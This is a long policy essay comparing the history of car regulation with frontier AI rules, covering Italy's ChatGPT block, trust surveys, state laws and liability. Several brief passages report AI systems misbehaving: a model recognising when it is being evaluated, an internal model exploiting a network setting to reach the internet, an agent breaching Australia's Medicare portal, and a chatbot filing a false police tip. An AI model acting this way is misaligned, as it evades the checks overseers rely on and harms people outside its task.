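The last figure, from OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* (September 2026), comes to about 145 users for every 1,000 people in the world. American car ownership reached that level in about 1924. But a car cost a large part of a year's wages, while anyone can use a chatbot for free, so we can learn little about the effect of rules from the difference in speed.

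ChatGPT had about 400 million weekly users when the first duties under the European Union's AI Act took effect in February 2025, and most American state laws on frontier AI came later. Mass use therefore didn't require binding AI rules, although general privacy and consumer law applied throughout. The Safety Act of 1966 also came after mass use, since most households already had a car when Congress passed it.

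ChatGPT's growth slowed after 2025. It went from 500 million weekly users at the end of March 2025 to 800 million in October, according to Digital Watch's *ChatGPT reaches 800 million weekly users as OpenAI’s value hits $500 billion*, but took almost five months to add the next 100 million. CTV News links the slowdown to competition from rivals, not to new rules, and people who switch to another company's chatbot are still using AI.

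Businesses have been slower to adopt AI. *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (Fortune, December 2026) reports Census Bureau figures showing that a quarter of US businesses use it, but more than 60 percent of computing and publishing firms do. This wide gap probably has more to do with how useful AI is to each industry than with regulation.

### Italy blocks ChatGPT for four weeks

The nearest thing to a natural experiment began on 1 April 2023, when Italy's data protection authority blocked ChatGPT. The authority said OpenAI had no legal basis for collecting personal data on a mass scale to train its models. OpenAI responded to the authority's concerns, and ChatGPT became available in Italy again on 28 April.

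Economists used GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code, to see what Italian developers did without it. Kreitmeir and Raschky (2023), in *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology*, reported a dramatic effect within three weeks of the block. A year later they replaced that paper with *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2024), which has more users and a different result. Bonabi, Bana and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Code*, followed developers for four months. All of them compared Italians with developers in countries that kept ChatGPT:

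| Study | Users | Comparison countries | Period | Main result in Italy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023 | 8,000 | Austria, France | About two weeks | Software releases fell by about 50% for two working days, then recovered |
| Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2024 | 36,000 | Austria, France, Spain | Four working days before, four after | No significant change in overall output |
| Bonabi and colleagues | 88,000 | France, Portugal | Eight weeks before, four during, four after | Coding activity fell by 6.4% |

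The 50 percent figure is the least reliable. It covers only releases, meaning finished versions of a program, by users who listed an employer or other organisation. On a typical day about 2.4 percent of these users published a release, and the block cut that by 1.2 percentage points. Broader measures of the same users' work did not change significantly.

The two later studies disagree about beginners. Kreitmeir and Raschky found that less experienced developers were about 10 percent more likely to produce something in the first two working days without ChatGPT, and that project owners accepted more of their code. They suggest that beginners had been losing time to wrong answers they couldn't recognise. Bonabi and colleagues found that beginners got the largest productivity gains from having ChatGPT. They also found that developers took up 8.4 percent fewer new programming languages during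 the block.

The four-month study probably gives a better estimate of the lasting effect, because software takes longer than four days to write. But over a longer period, other things that set Italy apart that spring are more likely to be mistaken for effects of the block.

None of these studies counted ChatGPT users, so they measure the block's effect on work but give only indirect evidence of its effect on use. Many Italians seem to have looked for a way round it. Kreitmeir and Raschky found that Google searches for virtual private networks, which can make a user appear to be in another country, jumped by 52 points on the first working day. Use of hidden entry points to Tor, a network that conceals a user's location, rose by about 9 percent that week. Searching for a workaround is not the same as using one. Prince Edward Island's motorists went further to get around restrictions on cars,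 sending theirs to Charlottetown by train.

A four-week block also can't show whether a rule builds trust in the long run. By the winter of 2024–25, 43 percent of Italians thought existing safeguards on AI were adequate, compared with 32 percent of people in France and 34 percent in Portugal. The authority's firmness may not explain the difference, because the figure was 42 percent in Spain, which never blocked ChatGPT.

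### Products that reached Europe late

Kreitmeir and Raschky list Google's chatbot Bard among the tools still open to Italians during the block. In fact Google had launched it only in the United States and Britain, and did not bring it to the EU until July 2023, after Ireland's data protection regulator had asked for more information about privacy. Other delays followed:

- Meta postponed its AI assistant in Europe in 2024, when the same Irish regulator objected to its plan to train on users' posts. Europeans got a limited version in March 2025, about a year and a half after Americans.
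- Apple held back its AI features from iPhones in the EU, citing the Digital Markets Act, a competition law. They arrived in spring 2025, about five months after the American release.
- Meta's licence for its Llama 3.2 models, released in 2024, excluded people and companies based in the EU from using the versions that could interpret images.

These delays kept some products from Europeans for a time. It is less clear whether Europeans used less AI as a result, because ChatGPT was available throughout the EU, except in Italy while it was blocked there. The laws involved concerned privacy and competition rather than safety, and companies that dislike a law have a reason to blame it for a late launch.

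A survey that asked employees in 17 countries whether they used AI at work, in 2022 and again in 2024, allows a rough comparison. The average share who did rose from 44 to 56 percent in the five EU countries and from 45 to 62 percent in the eight other rich countries. The five-point difference between those increases would fit with European rules having slowed adoption a little. But use rose by one point in Finland and by 18 in the Netherlands, under the same EU laws. It rose by 23 points in Britain, which kept the EU's data protection law after leaving. The wording of that law therefore can't explain the gap between Britain and the EU countries, though the way regulators enforced it might.

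### The June 2026 withdrawal

On 12 June 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend access to Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 for all foreign nationals, according to Xinhua's *Anthropic says U.S. government lifts export controls on its powerful AI models* (2026). The order covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic said it had to disable both models for every customer to be sure of complying.

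ABC News' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Claude models after cybersecurity alarm* (2026) links the order to cybersecurity concerns. The Commerce Department lifted the order on 30 June after a review (Miller, 2026, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*), and Anthropic began restoring access the next day.

For those 18 days the order reduced use of the two models to practically nothing, including among Americans whom it did not name. Its effect on AI use as a whole was surely much smaller, because customers could switch to Anthropic's other models or to a rival's. Measuring that effect would be difficult even with Anthropic's records. In 2023 French developers served as a comparison group for Italians who had lost access to ChatGPT, but in June 2026 every customer lost access at once, so there was no such group.

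The order could also have raised or lowered trust. Some customers may have taken the review as evidence that the models were safe, while others may have become wary of relying on a product that the government can shut off overnight.

### More use, less trust

The survey of 17 countries is part of a larger study by the University of Melbourne and KPMG, which funded it together. Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues (2025), in *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence*, report answers from more than 48,000 people in 47 countries, collected between November 2024 and January 2025. In the 17 countries with earlier data, people's average willingness to rely on AI fell from 4.3 to 4.0 on a seven-point scale between 2022 and 2024. Over the same period the share of employees using AI at work rose from 54 to 67 percent. Some countries show the pattern more sharply than others:

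| Country | Willingness to rely on AI, 2022 and 2024 (out of 7) | Employees using AI at work, 2022 and 2024 | Think safeguards are adequate, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 4.2, 3.9 | 37%, 66% | 29% |
| United Kingdom | 4.1, 3.7 | 37%, 60% | 33% |
| Germany | 4.2, 3.6 | 41%, 50% | 33% |
| Japan | 4.0, 3.3 | 49%, 51% | 23% |
| Finland | 3.4, 3.4 | 56%, 57% | 23% |
| Singapore | 4.4, 4.3 | 67%, 77% | 52% |
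| India | 5.4, 5.2 | 89%, 96% | 73% |

Use at work grew most in the United States, where fewer than a third of people thought the safeguards were adequate.

In the same study, people who think AI regulation is adequate are more likely to use AI (a correlation of 0.45) and much more likely to trust it (0.67). Countries show the same pattern, with India high on everything and Finland low on most things. These correlations fit the brakes story, but optimistic people may simply give favourable answers to every question about AI. If better safeguards caused more use, use should have grown fastest where confidence in the safeguards improved. Across the 17 countries, however, the correlation between changes in confidence and changes in use is about −0.1, which is practically zero.

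These opinions are also hard to treat as a response to law, because 83 percent of people in the full study did not know of any law, regulation or policy on AI in their own country. Gillespie and colleagues found no difference between countries covered by the EU's AI Act and other rich countries, either in awareness of regulation or in how adequate people thought it was. The Act's first duties had not yet taken effect, so this comparison is only a baseline for judging the Act later.

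The statistical model supporting Sioli's side, which shows a strong link between governance and trust, has a related weakness. Its governance measure combines belief in the safeguards with confidence in organisations such as universities, governments and technology companies. Someone who trusts Google or their local hospital would raise that score even with no view on regulation. The model also predicts whether people approve of AI, not whether they use it.

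More than half of the people surveyed were wary of trusting AI, yet two thirds used it regularly. Among employees who used it at work, about two thirds had relied on its output without evaluating it, and almost half admitted to breaking their employer's rules on AI. Most workers are more likely to encounter these rules than government regulation of AI, and the rules evidently don't stop people who find the tools useful.

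Newer surveys have similar results. A 2026 Pew survey of 5,119 American adults, reported in The Next Web's *Half of Americans now use AI chatbots* (2026), found that 49 percent used chatbots, 40 percent expected AI to harm society and 67 percent distrusted the government to regulate it. In another recent survey, reported by dev.ua, only 31 percent of Americans trusted their government to regulate AI responsibly, the lowest share of any country surveyed. The average was 54 percent. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) finds the most trust in Southeast Asia. In a Google-commissioned Ipsos survey (2026), more than half of respondents in 20 of 21 countries had used AI in the past year, so low trust in regulators has not kept most people from using it.

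### Would a safety label persuade anyone?

Gillespie and colleagues found that 70 percent of people thought AI regulation was necessary, ranging from 48 percent in India to 86 percent in Finland. When asked about particular assurances, such as human oversight, accuracy checks or a right to keep one's data out of the system, an average of 83 percent said these would make them more willing to trust AI. Independent certification was the least persuasive, at 74 percent. The questions about assurances were hypothetical and involved no trade-off, so it is unsurprising that most people said yes.

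Experiments give better evidence, because researchers can show a label to some people and not to others. *Certification Labels for Trustworthy AI* (Scharowski, Benk and colleagues, 2023), a survey of 302 people, found that a label certifying an AI system as trustworthy increased trust and willingness to use it. The effect was larger for high-stakes uses. *Do Citizens Trust Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence?* (Kleizen, Van Dooren and colleagues, 2023) found that telling people about protections on government AI, including compliance with the law, had little or no effect on their trust or support. People's existing trust in government and worries about privacy mattered more.

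The two results could both be right. A label tells people who are about to use a product something they already want to know, whereas a paragraph about legal compliance in a public programme may not. But both experiments measured what people said in a survey, so they can't show how many would have signed up for a certified system and rejected an uncertified one.

### A game with users, developers and regulators

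In *Trust AI Regulation?*, Alalawi, Bova and colleagues (2024) use game theory, which works out what people will do when the result depends on everyone's choices. In support of regulation, they note that cars and medical devices are regulated too, but that doesn't show that people bought cars because of regulation. Their game is more useful because it shows which conditions would have to hold for regulation to lead people to use AI.

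Each round has one user, one developer and one regulator, who choose at the same time:

- The user decides whether to use an AI system. A safe system is worth 4 points to them and an unsafe one is worth 4 × *ε*, where *ε* can be negative. Not using AI is worth nothing.
- The developer earns 4 points if the user adopts the system. Making it safe costs half a point, and an effective regulator can fine an unsafe developer 1.5 points.
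- The regulator receives 4 points of funding if the user adopts the system. Proper enforcement costs half a point in one version of the game and 5 points in another, and punishing a developer costs a further half point.

Players gradually copy whoever is doing best in their own group. In the basic game, regulators get their funding whether or not they enforce anything, so those who skimp on enforcement do better and the others copy them. Without fines, developers have no reason to pay for safety. Users then adopt AI if even an unsafe system benefits them (*ε* above zero) and refuse it if it harms them (*ε* below zero).

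Suppose an unsafe system does as much harm as a safe one does good (*ε* = −1). A user who can't tell them apart should then adopt AI only if more than half of developers are safe. Developers find safety worthwhile only if the share of users who adopt AI, multiplied by the share of regulators who enforce the rules, is above a third. If nine in ten users adopt AI but only three in ten regulators enforce the rules, the product is 0.27, so developers don't find safety worthwhile.

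Rewarding regulators for catching unsafe developers helps only partly. Once developers behave, there is nobody left to catch, so enforcement lapses and unsafe developers return. What works better is users who adopt AI only when the regulator has a good reputation, because a lax regulator then loses its funding. With cheap enforcement, a good regulator nets 3.5 points and a lax one gets nothing. With expensive enforcement, the good regulator loses a point, so nobody enforces the rules. Adoption then depends on two things:

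| | Unsafe AI still benefits the user | Unsafe AI harms the user |
|---|---|---|
| Cheap enforcement | People adopt AI anyway, and careful users make it safer | Careful users raise adoption from almost none to nearly everyone |
| Expensive enforcement | Careful users lower adoption | Almost nobody adopts AI |

The rapid spread of chatbots suggests that most users find a lightly regulated chatbot worth using. If so, good rules could make chatbots safer but could do little to raise adoption, and costly rules could reduce it. People may be more wary of an AI that manages their money or medicines, and effective regulation of such systems could bring in users who would otherwise stay away.

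That result depends on users knowing how good the regulator is, which is doubtful when most people can't name a single AI law. The game also includes only the user, the developer and the regulator. It leaves out people such as a patient whose records leak because somebody else used an AI agent, so it covers buyer trust but not public toleration.

Follow-up studies suggest that the results depend on how the players behave. *Do LLMs trust AI regulation?* (2025) put language models into the three roles, and the models trusted and cooperated less than the original game predicts. *Trust or Check?* (2026) defines trust as checking an AI system's work less often, so someone who uses a chatbot every day but checks everything it produces has adopted it without trusting it. According to the paper, if checking is too burdensome, developers can shift more and more risk onto their users.

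### After the Medicare breach

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent broke into a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The government did not hear of it until September. The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable," according to *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (Information Age, November 2026).

Before the breach, half of Australians used AI regularly and 65 percent expected it to bring benefits, but only 30 percent thought the safeguards were adequate, according to the Melbourne Business School survey. Australians were already using AI without much faith in the rules, so a breach that confirmed their doubts would not necessarily change their habits. Only a comparable survey taken after September could show whether it did.

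OpenAI's worldwide totals kept rising, but they can't show whether ChatGPT use fell in Australia. Half of Australia's adults is about 11 million people. If all of them used ChatGPT and one in ten stopped, the company's 1.2 billion weekly users would fall by less than 0.1 percent, and growth elsewhere could easily hide that.

Public opinion also seems slow to change. Ipsos' *Global Attitudes on AI 2026* (2026), a survey of 32 countries, finds that attitudes have changed little since a jump between 2022 and 2023, when ChatGPT appeared. Excitement and nervousness are now almost equally common, often in the same person. But a yearly survey could miss a reaction that lasted a few weeks, and an average across all 32 countries could hide a lasting reaction in Australia.

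Governments have reacted more visibly than customers. Australia's government began planning tighter rules after the breach. In the United States, two of the most capable models were closed to all customers in June because of cybersecurity fears, at a time when there was no sign of customers leaving on their own.

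## Which mechanisms could carry over to frontier AI

Governments have begun to write permanent rules for frontier AI, and several of these rules resemble ones that legislators once wrote for cars. The AI company Imbue recommends the car as a model, because society made a disruptive machine relatively safe and predictable while keeping it widely available. That took many kinds of rule, including number plates, insurance and brake standards. Each worked under particular conditions, and AI meets some of those conditions much better than others.

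### Three state laws and a voluntary accord

California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 take effect in January 2027. All three cover developers of frontier models, which they define as general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. Most duties apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

The central duty in the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) is to publish a safety framework, in which the company explains how it decides whether a model could cause a catastrophe and what it does to prevent one. A catastrophe is a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion of damage. The model must also have given expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, carried out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human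 oversight, or escaped control.

New York has brought its law closer to California's and cut its maximum fines by 90 percent (Morrison Foerster, *New York Amends the RAISE Act*). Illinois went further by requiring a yearly independent audit (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026).

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force from | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027 |
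| Published safety framework | Yes | Yes | From 2028 |
| Deadline to report a critical safety incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Registration with the state | No | Every two years | Every year |
| Independent audit | No | No | Every year from 2028 |
| Maximum fine | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

The federal government has so far relied mostly on promises. On 29 September 2026, AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments, with President Trump. Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026) reports that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due a month later.

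The European Union has a broader law, the AI Act, which has imposed duties on makers of general-purpose models since August 2025. But in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the rules for high-risk uses, such as hiring, from August 2026 to as late as December 2027, partly because the technical standards were not ready.

### Registration without a number plate

New York's car register worked because a police officer could read the letters on a car and find its owner. Motorists welcomed it because the same 1901 law stopped towns from banning cars.

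New York's new register lists AI developers. Under the New York Legislature's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1428*, a large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state without filing a disclosure statement that names its main owners and three people whom officials can contact. EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026) reports that registration has opened and that the attorney general has set up a unit to enforce the Act. The fine for not filing is $1,000 a day, or $365,000 a year, which is less than 0.1% of the revenue of the smallest company covered.

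This register may help officials reach the right person in an emergency, but it is not much like a number plate, because people already know who makes ChatGPT. A hospital or a bank may not know whose AI agent has just entered its computer system, or who sent it. The counterpart of a number plate would be a mark that an agent shows to every site it visits, which officials could trace to a responsible company. That could work for agents running on a developer's own computers, but anybody running a copied model at home could remove the mark or forge another, much as motorists lent each other their plates.

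California's SB 53 contains a small version of the 1901 bargain. It overrides any city or county rule adopted since the start of 2025 on how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk. Developers probably gain little from this, because few towns were likely to regulate the training of AI models, whereas many towns did harass motorists.

### One law or fifty

For cars, a state law that overrode town bans probably mattered more than a federal law would have, because most driving was local. But a company sells the same AI model everywhere, so the strictest state's rule can in practice apply nationwide. Conflicting state laws could therefore burden AI developers more than they burdened early motorists.

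So far the state laws hardly conflict. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the three as similar enough to amount to a de facto national standard, although Levi and colleagues describe an emerging patchwork. The laws' terms mostly support Davis Wright Tremaine's view, since a company that reports within 72 hours and hires an auditor would meet the strictest demands of all three. That could change. StateScoop's *New York’s RAISE Act 2.0 would expand AI oversight* (2026) describes a proposal for state-licensed auditors and possible limits on developers' computing power. A limit on computing power in one large state would be far harder to work around than a different reporting deadline.

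Both chambers of Congress have drafts that would override state AI laws. A House draft by Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan would do so for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). According to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026), it would also require audits of the leading developers twice a year, but House Democrats rejected it within hours. A Senate draft would combine pre-emption with a duty of care and let the federal government block unsafe models (Stan, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, 2026). McDaniel (2026), in *Congress is under pressure to act on AI*, finds lawmakers more willing to regulate than before but doubts they will act quickly.

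Londono (2026), writing for the libertarian Cato Institute in *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain*, argues that a federal law must replace the states' rules because a patchwork is "costly, confusing, and self-defeating." The history of the car only partly supports this. American car ownership grew very fast under a patchwork of state rules before the First World War. When Congress overrode state vehicle rules in 1966, it replaced them with federal standards. The driverless-car bills of 2017 offered no such standard, which is partly why they failed. The Senate draft follows the 1966 pattern more closely than a simple freeze on state laws would.

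### Safety standards that companies write themselves

A federal car standard usually sets a test and the result a car must achieve, while the state AI laws require a company to write its own framework, follow it and tell the truth about it. SB 53 lets the developer choose the thresholds at which it considers a model dangerous, and change them if it publishes its reasons within 30 days.

*The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*, from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), says that no law requires a developer's precautions to be adequate, and that each of the three leading developers has retreated from its safety commitments or worked around them in the past two years. Illinois's auditors will not ensure that precautions are adequate, since their job is to check whether a company has complied with the Act. A company could pass by faithfully following a weak framework.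 In *Trump's 'morally binding' AI pact is not enough* (2026), Tom Wheeler, a former chairman of the Federal Communications Commission now at the Brookings Institution, objects that the accord has a similar gap because it leaves the companies to define the scope of their own oversight.

One reason not to write AI tests into law is that a model may behave differently when it detects a test. Crash tests don't have this problem, because they measure a physical result that is much the same whoever is watching. OpenAI's system card for GPT-6.2 Astra, quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol: The System Card* (November 2026), reports that the model showed more signs of recognizing when it was being evaluated.

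In 2015 the US Environmental Protection Agency revealed that Volkswagen had programmed diesel cars to recognise an emissions test and to clean their exhaust fully only then. Researchers had exposed the difference by measuring exhaust on ordinary roads. Unlike Volkswagen's cars, an AI model can learn to recognise tests without anybody intending it, but the remedy is probably still to watch what the product does in normal use.

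Some standards avoid the problem because they apply to the laboratory rather than to the model's behaviour. Lorica (2026), in *Previewing the Debate Over Frontier AI Regulation*, considers security during training the least controversial thing to regulate. In September an internal OpenAI model exploited a faulty network setting to gain limited internet access, and OpenAI paused some training while it strengthened its safeguards. An inspector can check whether a training system has a live internet connection much as NHTSA can check whether a steering column collapses, which makes this the closest match between a car standard and an AI standard.

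The definition of a frontier model may also become outdated quickly. *Boiler Wrecks, Tainted Meat, and Other Red Flags* points out that the Chinese model DeepSeek R1 needed only about 3 percent of the 10^26 operations, yet it beat frontier models only months older on a test of general ability. Jared Kaplan of Anthropic wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026) that most of the Claude models released that year had used less than 10^26 operations, including some that advanced the frontier. If California counts operations in the same way, SB 53 did not require a transparency report for those models. The Locomotive Acts had the opposite flaw, because their definition came to cover light cars that Parliament had never considered.

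Carnegie Endowment (2025) suggests avoiding this problem by basing the rules mainly on the company instead of on each model. The state laws already do this in part by using a revenue threshold. Such a threshold should become outdated more slowly than one based on computing power, but it would miss a small company with a dangerous model.

### Approval before release and recall after it

Brad Smith, the president of Microsoft, wants AI companies to face stricter rules than American carmakers do. Mills (2026) reports in *AI Needs Safety Laws Like Washing Machines, Brad Smith* that in October 2026 Smith called for independent, government-led evaluation of AI products before release. Third Way's *Check Before Launch* proposes that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, an office in the Commerce Department, evaluate each model and decide whether it is safe enough to release. American carmakers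 certify their own vehicles, so the better precedent for Smith's proposal is medicine, where a company has to prove to the government that a new drug is safe before selling it.

How much advance approval matters depends on whether a company can withdraw the product. For most AI products, withdrawal works better than a car recall. A carmaker must persuade owners to bring their cars in, but Anthropic disabled two models for every customer when the government restricted them in June. Smith's proposed "emergency brakes", the power to shut down AI agents that go wrong, would rely on the same kind of control. New York is considering a similar measure, and Spangler (2026) reports in *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces* that the state could require an AI "kill switch".

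None of this works for open-weight models, whose developers publish the trained parameters for anyone to download. Once thousands of people have copies, no company or government can recall them. The best open-weight models are some months behind the leading closed ones, so withdrawing a closed model may just delay the spread of a dangerous ability. Only a check before release can keep an open model out of circulation, and the car industry offers no precedent for a product that customers can copy without limit.

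### Which accidents count

Officials could calculate American road deaths per mile because they had a count of deaths and an estimate of how far people drove. Comparisons between Waymo and human drivers depend on the same two things. Incident reporting should suit AI well, because a government can require companies to report problems without having to predict them.

The state laws define a reportable incident narrowly. SB 53 lists four kinds:

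- unauthorised access to a model's weights that results in death or injury
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has come about
- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury
- a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, outside a test, in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk.

Mills's example of an incident that mandatory reporting would cover is a false murder tip that Claude submitted to police. SB 53 would not have required a report, because nobody was hurt and the tip created no risk of catastrophe. It probably wouldn't cover an OpenAI agent's breach of Australia's Medicare portal either, although a government learned of that breach about three months late. A comparable rule for cars would have had police record only crashes that killed more than 50 people, which are far too rare for anyone to learn much about driving from them.

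The public will also have little access to the reports. California exempts them from its public records law, and New York will publish only anonymised totals, starting in 2028. Some secrecy is justified, since a detailed report could help an attacker. In *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation*, Narayan (2026) proposes that states exchange confidential reports through an existing platform for financial regulators. The Cruise case supports this idea, since California's DMV said it learned from another agency that the car had dragged a pedestrian.

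Wider reporting would be a cheap improvement. Legislators could require developers to report lesser incidents in confidence, along with the number of tasks their agents had carried out, so that regulators could calculate an incident rate. But companies would have an incentive to classify incidents as trivial, and regulators would need staff to check those classifications. New York's oversight office hired its first full-time employee only in September.

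### Who pays for the damage

*MacPherson v. Buick* made a carmaker liable to people who had not bought the car directly from it. Wheeler favours a similar principle for AI. Brookings' *With AI we need both competition and safety* argues that a provider has a duty to anticipate and reduce the harm its product may cause, and that courts have long applied this duty to new technologies. The three state laws do not give victims a comparable right to sue. New York's explicitly bars private lawsuits under the Act, and only the attorney general can enforce Illinois's law.

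It is also harder to say who the manufacturer is. Many AI products are one company's application running on another's model, much as MacPherson's Buick had a wheel made by another firm. By analogy, the company that sells the finished product would be responsible, but it usually can't inspect the model the way Buick could have tested the wheel. Cardozo left open whether the maker of a component should also be liable. That is probably the most important question for AI, because a handful of developers supply models to thousands of other firms.

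Compulsory insurance would be harder to carry over to frontier AI. Car insurers could set a premium because crashes were common and each claim was small relative to the insurer's reserves. Lorica doubts that a market for AI insurance could work until someone finds a way to price risks with so little history. Suppose an insurer covers a developer against a $100 billion disaster. If the chance is 1 in 1,000 a year, the annual premium must be at least $100 million. If it is 1 in 10,000, $10 million would be enough. Nobody has the records to tell which estimate is right, and few insurers could pay the claim.

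Insurance for ordinary AI mistakes is much more practical. Losses from a firm's AI agent sending wrong refunds or deleting a customer's files are frequent and limited, like those from most car crashes. Massachusetts made car insurance compulsory without any lasting effect on car ownership, so a similar rule for AI agents might well compensate victims without deterring many customers.

### Licences for users, and users who stop checking

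Rules for car users worked when police could see violations and stop people for them, as with primary seat belt laws. Most AI use happens in private, but the developer of a closed model can see how customers use it and close their accounts, so its role is similar to that of traffic police.

The June 2026 order against Anthropic exposed a gap in this system, because the company had no sure way to cut off only foreign nationals. Licensing access to the most dangerous abilities, such as finding flaws in computer security, would require companies to check who their customers are. That seems feasible for a few thousand security professionals, but licensing more than a billion ordinary chatbot users would be an enormous nuisance for little benefit. The American driving licences issued by post suggest that requiring a form without a test would achieve hardly anything.

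Risk compensation probably carries over to AI more directly than any rule does. Drivers adapt to safety features they notice, and people notice when an AI system is usually right. Suppose a model makes mistakes in 10 of every 100 answers, and a user checks 60 percent of the answers and catches every mistake in them. Four mistakes get through. A better model makes mistakes in only 5 of every 100 answers, so two would get through if the user still checked 60 percent. If the user checks only 20 percent, four still get through, and the drop in checking has offset 100 percent of the improvement. If the user checks 40 percent, three get through, an offset of 50 percent.

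Developers, like drivers, can respond to safeguards by taking more risk. A company that trusts its safeguards may release a more capable model or give an agent more freedom, which is what Prabhakar meant by brakes that let you go faster. If the safeguards then fail, much of the harm may fall on people who never used the product. Evaluating a rule that requires safeguards therefore means measuring the harm that remains, as Peltzman did with road deaths, though his method was crude.

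### Harm that nobody can count in time

In 1930, 31,204 Americans died on the roads. A rule that prevented one death in ten would have saved about 3,000 people that year, a large enough drop to look for in the statistics. State AI laws mostly address harm that may happen once or never, so their effect may not be measurable in the same way.

Suppose, for illustration, that the chance of an AI catastrophe is 10 percent a year. The chance of four years without one would then be about 66 percent. If a new rule halved the yearly chance to 5 percent, the chance of four years without one would rise to about 81 percent. Four years without a catastrophe would therefore be very weak evidence about whether the rule had worked or had ever been necessary. The natural experiments that economists used to study seat belt laws cannot help with a catastrophe of this kind. They might help with fraud, data breaches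 and other frequent harms, which the state laws mostly leave out.

Inspection also differs, because NHTSA can buy a car from a dealer and crash it, but a regulator can't buy a model that a company has not released. In a Hoover Institution paper, Koonin argues that this kind of verification problem makes AI fundamentally harder to police than earlier technologies with both civilian and military uses.

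Lawfare proposes copying the financial industry, where firms regulate themselves through a body whose binding rules need government approval. Lorica warns that private inspectors can go wrong, as the credit rating agencies did before the financial crisis, when banks paid them to rate the banks' own securities. Lorica prefers the model of Underwriters Laboratories, which has long tested how products fail. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* raises a problem that neither finance nor cars had. An AI inspector's findings would include national security secrets, such as how to attack a computer network, and foreign spies would try to steal them.

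The pace of AI development adds to all these difficulties. Carmakers usually release new models once a year, and the automatic braking standard that Congress ordered in 2021 will not apply to them until 2029 at the earliest. AI developers release new models several times a year. A rule that prescribed detailed technical measures for AI would probably be out of date before it took effect.

### Rigid early rules against voluntary promises

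*Boiler Wrecks*, by the law student Keith Lindsey, makes the best historical case against detailed early rules. It argues that Parliament reacted sensibly in 1865 to the engines it knew but could not have foreseen how small they would become. California's SB 1047 could have had the same problem. Its final version let officials adjust the computing threshold from 2027, but gave them no way to lower the $100 million cost threshold as training became cheaper.

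Lindsey's note calls for independent experts and for proof of safety before harm occurs, so it doesn't support people who cite the red flag against all AI regulation. It recommends the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's practice of stationing inspectors permanently at power plants. The state laws avoid the red flag mistake by prescribing almost no technical measures, but this flexibility also means they don't require any particular level of safety.

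In her 2024 essay for AEI, Howell argued that regulators tend to manage the risks they already understand, so the flag guarded against the dangers of horses. AI rules could likewise use tools from older industries that miss the new danger. This is a good reason to be wary of checklists, but a much weaker objection to incident reporting, which is how regulators find out about dangers they did not expect. It also doesn't fit every part of SB 53, since a model escaping its developer's control is hardly a risk carried over from an older technology.

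Advocates of binding rules start with companies' incentives. *Radical Optionality* accepts that developers have good reasons to avoid a disaster, which would ruin their reputations and bring strict regulation, but argues that competition still pushes them to move too quickly. Wheeler (2026) is likewise concerned, in *Why AI safety requires more than industry self-regulation*, that laboratories should make decisions in the public interest. Smith told interviewers that voluntary commitments are "no longer sufficient" because less scrupulous developers can simply opt out. Ford's experience in 1956, when buyers did not reward it much for safety features, somewhat supports the view that a market won't provide enough safety on its own.

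Smith's claim that washing machines face more safety rules than AI is overstated now that California's law and parts of the EU's are in force. ARI's narrower complaint, that no law requires the precautions to be adequate, is more accurate. Microsoft could gain from rules that smaller rivals would struggle to afford, although that doesn't make Smith wrong. Sarah Friar, OpenAI's chief financial officer, was more cautious at a summit in Ireland, where, according to Mills, she supported cooperation among developers but warned that slowing down too much would leave cyber defenders behind the attackers.

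Londono (2026), in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, welcomes a voluntary document from the White House and leading AI companies as a path towards self-regulation, but notes that it leaves important questions open. The car industry's record suggests that voluntary promises work best when they are easy to keep. Carmakers kept their promise to fit automatic braking, but then challenged the far more demanding federal standard in court.

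### Would a catastrophe end public toleration?

One terrible accident could turn the public against AI as a whole, and AI companies should find this the most persuasive argument for safety rules. According to Lawfare, 80 percent of American adults already want the government to regulate AI safety even if progress slows. *A Three-Point Plan for AI Regulation* (Schneier and Sanders, 2026) cites an October survey in which 80 percent of Democrats and 61 percent of Republicans wanted stricter rules.

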